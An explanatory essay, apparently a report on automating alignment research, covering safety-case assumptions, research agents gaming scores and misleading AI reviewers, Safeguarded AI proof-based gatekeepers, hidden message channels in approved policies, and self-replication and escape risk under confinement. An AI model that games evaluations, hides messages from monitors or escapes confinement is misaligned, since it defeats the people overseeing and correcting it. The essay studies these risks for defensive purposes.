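Now suppose that all ten experiments assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case any model would behave well in all ten and the results tell us nothing. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is now

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that Agent 1 is unsafe is 0.101 / (0.101 + 1), or about 9%. An assessor who overlooks the shared assumption would report a risk of 1 in 1,000 when the right figure is about 1 in 11.

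Ten more favourable results from the same kind of experiment would still leave the risk at about 9%, because nearly all of it comes from the assumption. A single favourable result from an experiment that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower it to about 5%. If researchers instead showed that the assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, the risk would drop to about 1%.

In practice nobody knows the figure is 10%, and people may not know the assumption is there. Bowkis and colleagues observe that some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internal activity. Less obvious ones come from the agents' shared training or from biases common among human reviewers. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.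 And if agents start to design the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure affects all the research that uses it.

A reader commenting under *Alignment is not solved* argues that human research corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of a field's research, the field loses much of that protection. Developers could use models from several companies, but these models learn from much of the same text, so they are unlikely to be fully independent.

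Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Such a network would give the right answer in the example above, but only if someone had thought to include the assumption. Current methods for splitting up a question don't solve the problem either, because they mostly treat combining the answers as straightforward.

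Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more carefully. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed studies alone, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would have less to read, but if the original papers share a false assumption, a faithful summary will probably share it too.

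### Cheating by research agents

When researchers give agents a score to improve, some agents find ways to raise it without solving the problem. In Anthropic's April experiment, Wen and colleagues saw kinds of cheating that none of them had predicted. Some agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, and others used the scoring server's replies to work out correct answers. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, as a programmer would, but this bypassed the weak teacher the experiment was supposed to study.

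When the researchers fixed loopholes, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, agents used their submissions more carefully. This behavior does not require a hidden aim, since the agents were pursuing the score the researchers had given them.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In ten, it built training data to resemble the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. Some cases fall into more than one of these groups. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

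These figures are best read as a minimum. An AI monitor read the record of each attempt in pieces and gave each piece a suspicion score from 1 to 5. A second model reviewed the suspicious records in full, so records the monitor failed to flag got no second review. A trick spread over several pieces may look harmless in each one, and the monitor probably worked best when the agent had written down what it was doing. The monitors and agents were all versions of Claude, so they may have tended to miss the same things.

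Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself. A scheming model could also corrupt the research on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside because their argument doesn't depend on it.

A cheating monitor should give its lowest suspicion score to an agent that follows every rule but draws the wrong conclusion from its results, because an honest mistake isn't cheating. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by benchmarks chosen in advance instead of open-ended human judgement. This is true of the individual repairs, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure what matters and whether a model that passes them is safe enough to use.

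### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents do when they have no score to raise. Clubic reported on this study. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original researchers then graded it. The original papers' findings weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look them up.

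One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is working with data unlike the examples it was given.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The research team stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they later rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

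The agent with the data-table question tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". A safety assessment can fail in the same way, because a model may still be scheming even if six tests find no sign of it.

AI reviewers had pointed out the same flaw. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues caution that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate,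 because both papers were bad.

Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents, which do work delegated by the main agent, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The papers failed because of poor judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers.

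This is partly reassuring, because Bowkis and colleagues worry about bad research that looks good, and each expert could tell that their paper was bad. But the experts had spent months on the same question before they read the agent's answer. A developer assessing a new kind of model would rarely have a reviewer who had already done the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. To check whether the failures came from the model or the software around it, they ran the data-table question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. That agent used more realistic data but otherwise failed in similar ways, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. They plan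 further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which could do better.

People can also underestimate agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

### Starting with research that people can check

Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this worry in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), but argues that the order in which people automate the research can help. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as PGR. Ordinary empirical science takes more interpretation, but researchers can test competing interpretations with new experiments. Mathematics can be checked formally. People can evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the long-term future,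 only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks people have a good record in empirical science and a fairly weak one in conceptual research.

He would therefore automate the empirical and formally checkable work first, and use the results to get better at evaluating the rest. For example, agents could test fifty versions of debate on questions that experts can answer, and people could then use the best version on questions that experts can't. Agents could also do a lot of work on how training generalises, on detecting scheming, and on interpreting models' internal activity.

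Carlsmith also sets the modest target of evaluating research as well as top human experts do. He argues that if people could solve alignment on their own, they must be able to recognise good research. But he sees a gap in this argument. When a colleague hands you a result, you usually have good reason to think she was trying to get it right. You have less reason to think this of an agent trained on approval, so you have to rely more on the result itself.

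He concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first expert-level research agents without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues differ from him most here, because they expect this step to produce some of the worst errors. His plan could still make the step easier. In the example of the ten experiments, one favourable result from a different method nearly halved the risk, and better tools for examining a model's internal activity could supply such results. But thousands of automated experiments would also give people much more evidence to combine.

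Leike answers in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made much of the field measurable. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong training and some kinds of oversight, automated audits measure how well production models behave, and automated attacks test the safeguards around a model that might misbehave. For the rest of the field, he suggests, people could write a rubric, have agents optimise against it, fix the weaknesses they exploit, and repeat until the rubric is hard to cheat. If agents lack research taste, they could try many ideas, pick the most interesting results and replicate those many times.

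The April experiment gives some reason to doubt the plan for rubrics, since agents kept finding new loopholes after each fix. A rubric for research taste would probably have more loopholes than a scoring server. Replication helps weed out lucky runs, but it doesn't test an assumption that all the runs share. Leike's better argument is that people can still understand the work of a human-level research agent, because alignment research is their own field. The verdicts on the two papers support this, but they also show that a careful verdict can require a lot of expertise.

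### Whether alignment can keep up with capabilities

Even if both replies are right about alignment research, agents may speed up capabilities research more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research has tighter feedback loops. A researcher who misjudges an idea for making a model more capable usually finds out when the model scores no better, and has lost some computing time, whereas if they misjudge an alignment method, the model may still pass every audit.

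Carlsmith replies that the same problems hold back capabilities research. Agents cheat on coding tasks and flatter the people who ask them for research plans, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix this. The study of the two papers supports him, because its agents failed at ordinary machine-learning research. Teaching agents to abandon a bad approach in that field will probably improve much of their alignment research too.

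Carlsmith doesn't rely too much on other fields producing general fixes. Mistakes in those fields may do less harm, he notes, and the fixes may come too late if capabilities are already improving very quickly. Commercial pressure also works best where someone eventually notices the failure. Customers complain if a coding agent writes bad payment software. But if a safety assessment reports a risk of 0.1% when the right figure is 9%, the model will most likely turn out to be safe anyway, and nobody will learn that the assessment was wrong.

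The measures that Leike describes narrow the gap where they apply, and the August study shows that agents can make real progress on them. But Chen and colleagues expect this progress to slow. Their training runs took half an hour, so each agent could make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for two days, an agent can observe only one attempt in that time. Carlsmith concludes that slowing capabilities research would remain extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research.

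The severity of the problem depends on how often reviewers miss an agent's errors, which researchers could measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers can compare the agents' answers with the correct ones.

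## AI-built models of the world for proving that a plan is safe

A safety assessment can persuade its readers and still be wrong. David Dalrymple's proposal for safe AI relies on a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from the earlier ones, however persuasive the argument sounds. An AI system would have to use a world model, a formal, checkable description of how part of the world behaves, to prove that its plan is safe. People would need to understand the world model and decide which outcomes are unacceptable, but they wouldn't need to understand the plan or the proof.

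Dalrymple published the idea in December 2022, under the online name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that was powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI threatens a catastrophe but would not become a worse threat itself. The architecture's name comes from Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, which argues for combining human guidance with many AI systems instead of trusting one opaque agent.

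The idea then became a research programme funded by the UK government through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA hired Dalrymple to run the programme and pays universities, companies and non-profits to do the work. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. The programme's first thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), largely replaced the 2022 post.

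### From a world model to an approved plan

The thesis names the balancing of electricity grids as a possible early use. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to decide which power stations run and when batteries charge. With some invented details, the two documents together describe the following process:

1. Assistants read scientific papers and engineering records and write a formal model of the grid, including how demand changes with the weather and how often power stations fail. Engineers review each addition, much as programmers review code. Other assistants search for events that the model allows but that would surprise an engineer, since these may reveal mistakes.
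2. The operator, the regulator and the public agree on which outcomes are unacceptable, and assistants translate this into the language of the model. Other assistants look for outcomes that satisfy the rules but that people would still hate.
3. An AI system trains a policy, here a neural network that chooses an action for each state of the grid. It also searches for a proof that the policy meets the specification.
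4. A small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If the checker accepts it, people decide whether to use the policy. While the policy runs, software compares incoming data with the model, and a more cautious backup policy takes over if the safety check on the main one fails.

Dalrymple calls the AI that does this work a gatekeeper because it lets another AI system act only within limits people have agreed on. He contrasts it with ordinary safety tests, which try a limited number of questions and give little assurance about any others. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, whereas even Petri simulates only one situation at a time.

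### A proof about a power grid

Without the AI controller, the grid in this example has a 0.10% chance of a serious outage each day. The controller would save a lot of fuel, so the operator is willing to accept a daily risk of up to 0.11%.

Storms and other causes that the controller can't affect account for 0.09%. The rest of the risk comes from a large power station shutting down when reserves are low. The controller would run low reserves on 5% of days. Engineers can't say exactly how likely a shutdown is, only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 0.28% a day. In the worst case, the total risk is

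0.09% + (0.05 × 0.28%) = 0.104%.

The AI proves that the risk stays below 0.105%, rounding up slightly along the way. This is under the 0.11% limit, so the policy passes.

The calculation uses a range of probabilities for a shutdown. If the engineers had used only the midpoint, 0.19%, the total would have been 0.0995%, and the controller would have appeared to make the grid slightly safer. Dalrymple wants world models to keep such ranges wherever nobody can justify a single number, and the proof must hold for every value in the range. He bases this on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that combines ordinary probability with worst-case reasoning.

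The AI also has to supply a certificate, which is extra information that makes its answer easy to check. One type that the thesis lists is a barrier certificate. For the grid, this could be a formula that gives every possible state *x* a score *B*(*x*), which is never negative. The checker then has to confirm three things:

- *B* is at most 0.00105 at the start of the day.
- *B* is at least 1 in every state that counts as an outage.
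- Whatever state the grid is in, the policy's next action does not raise the expected score. In symbols, E[*B*(next state)] ≤ *B*(*x*), for every probability the model allows.

Together, these facts mean that the chance of an outage that day is at most 0.105%. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1.05, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1.05/1,000 (0.105%) chance of ever reaching £1,000.

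Finding a suitable formula may take an enormous search, but checking it is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that does the search. If the AI submits a false certificate, by mistake or on purpose, one of the conditions fails. But the checker must be correct, and Dalrymple therefore wants it to be simple enough for people to verify by hand with a proof assistant.

The thesis also gives an example of a stricter kind of limit, which counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a different controller prevents half of the usual outages but causes an equal number of new ones. The total risk is still 0.10% a day, so this controller passes the operator's test. But half of that risk, 0.05%, falls on people who would otherwise have kept their power. The controller would fail if the operator allowed it to cause new outages on no more than 0.01% of days.

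### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

Now suppose a popular solar inverter, the device that connects rooftop panels to the grid, has a software fault that makes every unit switch off at once when the voltage dips. Nobody knows about the fault, so the model treats inverter failures as independent. The new controller causes a voltage dip on 2% of days, and one dip in 100 switches off enough solar power to cause an outage. This adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% to the daily risk, so the real figure is 0.124%, which is over the limit.

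The proof correctly shows that the risk is below 0.105% in a grid where inverters fail independently, but in the real grid they don't. A better checker wouldn't help, because it would still only compare the proof with the model.

The operator would also struggle to notice the problem from experience, because a daily risk of 0.104% means an outage about every 2.6 years on average, and 0.124% means one about every 2.2 years. Monitoring could reveal the problem sooner. If a small dip switches off 500 inverters together, the data contradict the model, and the operator can investigate before a large dip causes an outage. This works only if sensors record the inverters and the fault appears in a small event first.

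In his 2022 post, Dalrymple names four hypotheses that the plan depends on. The first is that people can build and understand a good enough world model. The second is that they can state rules that keep humanity safe without defining everything people value. The third is that AI can find proofs for useful policies. The fourth is that developers can train systems to work towards a goal only until a deadline, which lets people change course. He argues that if any of these is false, people will find out before they use the system, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

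This is convincing for proofs, since a policy without a proof is not used, but much less so for the world model. The inverter fault did not prevent a proof, and nothing in the proof suggested the fault.

### How the plan confines the AI

Dalrymple doesn't assume that the AI searching for policies is aligned, and he thinks it may eventually be far more capable than people. He therefore makes confinement part of the design. The AI runs on isolated hardware, its output is narrowly limited, and no one may use that output without a proof. He set out these ideas at different times.

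The 2022 post limits what the planning system knows by making the formal world model its only source of information, but it does not mention isolated hardware. The hardware measures come from Dalrymple's August 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, where he writes that developers should keep superintelligent capabilities "in a box" and take out only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that it is safe. Before training a dangerous model, they would verify the software that isolates it. They would also restrict physical access to the machines and make the hardware erase its contents if anyone broke in.

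The 2024 thesis sets a looser requirement, a secure environment for the programme's machine-learning work, mainly to prevent leaks of model weights and ideas for algorithms. Dalrymple was worried about misuse, since a method that makes AI reliably follow any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one. The thesis still requires a proof before a policy is deployed, but it doesn't describe an isolated box, probably because the programme planned to start with existing models and fairly ordinary problems such as supply chains.

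Restricting an AI's output to policies for a formal model removes many opportunities for it to manipulate people, because an operator who receives a policy and a certificate never has to read the AI's explanation of why the policy is good. But a policy can still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules for the grid all meet the specification equally well, the AI can send 10 bits of information to an accomplice by choosing a particular one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

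In forum comments, davidad proposes several ways to limit hidden communication. The specification could allow only one correct answer, which leaves no room for a message. If answers differ only in a detail such as the order of a list, software could sort the list before anyone sees it. For harder cases, he suggests a limit of perhaps 2 bits a day. That would allow 730 bits a year, or about 90 characters of text. At that rate, smuggling out a model with four billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take almost 90 million years.

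Many real problems have too many acceptable answers to enforce such a strict limit. In those cases, Dalrymple would penalise the AI for choosing answers that are unusual among the acceptable ones, but he says he hasn't worked out all the details. He wanted to fund an experiment by the end of 2025 on whether an AI could hide harmful messages in designs that pass their safety checks.

The restrictions also limit what the AI can be used for. Dalrymple thinks the most likely failure is that no useful action can meet the safety rules, so the system does nothing. He argues that valuable tasks would still be possible, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings. But a boxed system could not simply answer people's questions. It would also be little help with the parts of alignment research that are hard to supervise, because nobody knows how to formally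 specify a sound safety assessment.

### How complete the world model has to be

In their April 2023 explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie point out that a good enough world model might need a large part of human knowledge. Nobody can simulate even a single room molecule by molecule, so the model would have to combine theories at many scales. Much of what people know also isn't written in a form a computer can use.

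Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to cover everything, because a careful proof requirement keeps the AI away from what the model leaves out. For example, developers wouldn't need a complete theory of physics to stop an AI from interfering with experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If the model can't be used to prove that interfering is safe, a policy that allows interference fails the check.

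This reply works when people know what they are uncertain about. In the grid example, a cautious engineer could cover the unknown fault by allowing for any number of inverters failing together whenever the voltage dips. But in the worst case every dip would then cause an outage, so the risk would be over 2% a day, about 19 times the limit, and the controller would fail the safety check. If engineers are this cautious about every device, almost no useful policy will pass. If they are less cautious, they have to guess which surprises are possible. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that infra-Bayesian models help only with uncertainties people have thought of.

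People also have to check the model itself, and they are bad at reading formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple acknowledges this difficulty, but replies that scientific principles and requirements are much simpler than engineering blueprints, so people can understand what a plan must achieve even if they can't follow the plan. He also points to Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. This example only partly supports him, because Google can correct mistakes after release, but people might not get a second chance with a superintelligent system.

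Human minds are especially hard to model. A reader of the 2023 list asked how anyone could formally rule out an AI that drives people insane through persuasion. Dalrymple answers that the AI would only submit a policy and a proof, so it would not be arguing with people about values. He would also leave the model very uncertain about how people react, so that the AI couldn't make plans that rely on manipulating them. He concedes that someone could replace this safeguard with a detailed model of how people respond to language, but he considers that misuse, which he would address through worldwide controls on computing hardware.

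### Software flaws and the difficulty of proofs

Unknown software flaws raise a similar difficulty. A grid controller sends its commands through computers that may contain security flaws nobody has discovered. If the model only represents software that works as intended, the proof doesn't cover a policy that exploits such a flaw, even by accident, but no model can include every undiscovered flaw.

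One answer is to verify the software too. HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, showed that this can work. It used formally proven components, including a small operating-system core called seL4. Ammann reports in the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that such proofs have historically scaled poorly to larger systems. An electricity grid runs on vastly more software than a helicopter. The alternative is to reject any action that might trigger a flaw, which again risks paralysis.

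Even with a perfect model, the AI may not find a proof. Another reader of the 2023 list doubted that anyone could check all the states of a realistic world model. The usual solution is to group similar states, for example by treating all demand between 30 and 31 gigawatts as the same, but this loses precision. Dalrymple replies that the limits on risk can still be valid, though they may be too loose to be useful. In the grid example, a rough grouping might prove only that the risk is below 0.13%, and the controller "would not exit the box" even if it were safe.

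Kolly and Segerie report that researchers could verify neural networks of about 100 neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. This is rapid progress, but checking how a network responds to an input is easier than checking what happens when it controls a power grid for a day. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing methods to scale well and is counting on AI to find better proofs. He thinks the language for building world models may be the hardest part of the plan.

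### Who agrees to the limits, and who pays

Someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. In the 2022 design, a program calculates how each policy would affect each group of stakeholders and chooses a compromise, which the groups' representatives then review. Dalrymple suggested starting the bargaining from the average result of letting one randomly chosen person decide. A critic objected that a few fanatics who want others to suffer could then force everyone to make concessions. Dalrymple answered that the randomly chosen person could choose only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. This prevents open cruelty, but it requires agreement on what counts as worse off.

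Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that the world model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. He gave no detailed estimate to check this against. Kolly and Segerie think the leading AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. That delay could cost more than the project itself, since the companies could lose a great deal of money if a competitor carried on.

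In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple responds with a simple game-theory model. Each of two rivals chooses between ordinary AI development and a slower path that uses superhuman AI only with proven limits. Dalrymple estimates that people currently expect the slower path to take 30 years and bring in 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, so neither rival wants to take it. If a successful programme convinced them that the slower path would take less than 15 years and capture more than 5% of the value, each would prefer it as long as the other also chose it.

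The model shows why ARIA wanted commercial demonstrations, since evidence that proven systems can make money might change what both rivals expect. But each rival would still have to trust the other to keep to the slower path. The thresholds also depend on the assumed likelihood of an AI catastrophe, which the rivals may disagree about.

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit that would train AI systems to write world models, find proofs and produce policies that are easy to verify. It funded up to five teams to write full proposals, but cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the latest models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that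 he would probably have rejected all the teams.

This is a sensible reason not to pay for skills that AI companies are already developing, such as writing code and mathematical proofs. It is a weaker reason not to pay for work those companies have less reason to do. A company can sell a model that writes proofs but may see little profit in training policies to be easy to verify.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, had taken over as director, and davidad's forum profile now lists the post as a past role. Ammann moved the £18 million to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. For example, verified software can protect a power station from attack even if AI companies never adopt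 a gatekeeper. The new aim is a large change from the first thesis, in which the programme hoped to show that powerful AI should be used only with proven guarantees.

The tools include a database for many AI agents working in parallel. It would store a theorem only with a proof that passes the checker, so agents could build on each other's results without having to trust each other. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Ammann expects these tools to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because errors can then remain mostly in the specifications and assumptions. In the grid example, such a tool would have to prompt an engineer to ask whether inverters fail independently.

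The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that now link power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He argued that feedback comes faster in computing than in most industries, and that AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. It is also easier to prove things about software than about a whole electricity grid, because a program's code already describes it exactly. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and about what an attacker can do.

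ARIA has since invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. A separate team will try to break each system. This addresses the weakness in the grid example, because attackers don't have to respect the assumptions in a proof. If they get in, they have found either a bug in a part the proof didn't cover or an assumption that is false.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's list of possible applications includes operating-system cores with machine-checked proofs, which are close to what Dalrymple wanted for the box in 2023. The programme could therefore help confine AI systems even if nobody builds the gatekeeper. Even with a secure box, though, people would still need the world model before they could safely carry out the AI's plans.

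## Why these assistants need to be confined

Dalrymple's plan includes a secure box because he doesn't assume that the AI inside it is aligned. Developers who want AI critics, debaters or research agents are in much the same position, and the argument for confining their assistants goes like this:

1. A useful assistant has to be highly capable and needs access to code, computing power and models.
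2. Developers need its help before anyone has established that it is aligned.
3. They will therefore run powerful systems whose alignment nobody has verified.
4. If such a system escapes or someone steals it, people may lose the chance to correct their mistakes.
5. Developers therefore have to confine it.

### Powerful help from unverified systems

The help has to come from a capable model. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic improved the judge's verdicts only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that can find a double-refund bug in a million lines of payment software can probably find security flaws there too, and finding security flaws in a sandbox is one way to break out of it.

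Assistants' need for access varies more than their need for capability. A critic only has to read code and list its faults, while a research agent has to run programs and train models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, write that AI systems doing research inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Some agents could manage with less. When Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it could only create training data, and an agent with that job doesn't need to handle the other model's weights. Developers can therefore often cut an assistant's access without losing its help, but they can't do the same with its capability.

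In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. If they could be certain of this, the argument for confinement wouldn't apply to Agent 0, at least as far as escape is concerned. But evidence can only show that this is probable, and the current evidence is fairly weak. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports a similar view from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who describes large models as grown rather than designed and says that researchers may understand parts of a model without being able to explain the whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*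 (2026) reports that AI companies also acknowledge that they lack clear ways to keep increasingly capable models under human control.

Developers could wait until people had solved alignment without AI help, but they would then have much less need for these assistants. They could also decide not to build systems this powerful. The argument for confinement applies only if developers run the assistants, and it doesn't settle whether they should.

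### When a mistake becomes permanent

Developers can correct most of the mistakes they make with a research agent. If an agent starts deleting test results, an engineer can stop it, restore the files and change its training. This works because the agent runs on machines the developer controls. If the agent has copied itself to computers in three countries, people have to find and disable every copy, and changing the developer's own version won't affect the others. Someone who has stolen the weights can also keep running the model after the developer has withdrawn it.

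UK AISI tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a simulated cloud provider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies on new computers and keep them running. UK AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

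The tasks are simplified, and an agent that can do each part may still fail at the whole. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Given ten independent attempts that nobody notices, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, so it matters a lot whether developers notice the failed attempts.

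UK AISI treats RepliBench mainly as a way to rule replication out, since a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. As scores rise, replication becomes harder to rule out this way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since completed the whole process in tests, although the researchers instructed them to do so and used deliberately vulnerable servers.

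Many escapes would do far less damage. An agent that breaks into a neighbouring computer to finish its task faster may cause little harm, and people can shut it down. An escape becomes permanent only if the system can keep itself running somewhere that people can't find or reach. The risk of this is probably low for most current agents, but the plan is to use a more capable agent in every round.

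### What each programme would lose

Training through critiques or debate depends on a score. If Alice, the debater who proposes a solution, can write to the computer that stores the scores, she can give herself a perfect one for any answer. Anthropic reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that models can generalise from training in simpler settings to tampering with their own reward. Developers can prevent this by keeping the judge on a machine that the debaters can't reach. But Alice can still fool the judge through her solution, as the model in Google DeepMind's experiment did by impersonating the judge.

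The debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched also relies on confinement. If the agent could leave files that survive data centre resets, it would need only four runs, with five bad actions in each, to reach the twenty bad actions needed for sabotage in the earlier example.

A research agent's mistakes can outlast the agent because its work goes into the next model. UK AISI's *Technical primer* points out that each generation of AI shapes the next one more as AI does a greater share of the work. Sarma and colleagues warn that a compromised research agent could subtly influence future systems. Suppose a research agent fills some of Agent 2's training data with code that contains a particular security flaw, and Agent 2 learns to write code with the same flaw. Switching off the research agent wouldn't fix Agent 2, which may already be writing training data for Agent 3.

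Isolating the agent doesn't solve this problem, because its job is to pass work on to the next model. Reading the data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Anthropic reported that a model can become misaligned by training on a misaligned model's reasoning, even if that reasoning is aligned. Developers therefore also have to control what leaves the sandbox and decide which agents may produce training data. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' August study, an agent that edited its code after a monitor had approved it needed a new approval before the evaluator would score the method.

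Dalrymple's gatekeeper depends on confinement most directly. In the power grid example, the proof bounds the risk from the approved policy, but it doesn't cover the AI that found the policy. Suppose this AI has a 0.01% chance each day of reaching the grid's control network some other way and causing an outage. The total risk could then be as high as 0.105% + 0.01% = 0.115%, above the operator's 0.11% limit, even though the proof is correct. If the AI could alter the proof checker, it could get any policy approved.

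### A one-in-a-million event with 30,000 agents

Even very rare escapes become common if a developer runs enough agents. Suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic's most-used internal platform runs at once, work all day, and one agent-hour in a million leads to an escape. This rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The expected number of escapes is then

30,000 × 24 × (1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.7 a day,

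or about five a week. To expect no more than one escape a year, the developer would need a rate of about one in 263 million agent-hours.

Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing the agents first. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that hasn't happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's April experiment took 800 agent-hours. If agents worked that long without an escape, the rate could still be as high as one in 267. To show that it is below one in 263 million, a developer would need about 790 million agent-hours without an escape, or three years of work by all 30,000 agents.

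Separate barriers help much more than longer tests. If a second barrier stops 99% of the escapes that get past the first, expected escapes fall from 263 a year to between two and three. This assumes that the two barriers don't share a weakness.

The calculation also gives only an average, and the agents may not fail independently. *When AI Agents Clash*, a press report on an Anthropic study, notes that a bad decision by one agent can rapidly spread to others that run on similar models. An average of 0.7 escapes a day could therefore mean none for six weeks and then thirty within an hour. The quiet weeks would give a security team no warning, and a team that could handle one escape a day might be unable to handle thirty at once.

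### Would an aligned assistant need confinement?

Until people know that an assistant is aligned, confining it protects them in case it isn't. If they did know, confinement would only get in its way, because an aligned assistant wouldn't try to escape. An aligned assistant should have little reason to object to being confined in the meantime, because it would understand why people can't yet rely on its claim to be aligned.

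Alignment also doesn't prevent outsiders from stealing a model's weights, and they may be able to misdirect an aligned agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. It makes sense to relax some restrictions on what an agent can do as the evidence about its behaviour improves, but the weights still need as much protection as before.

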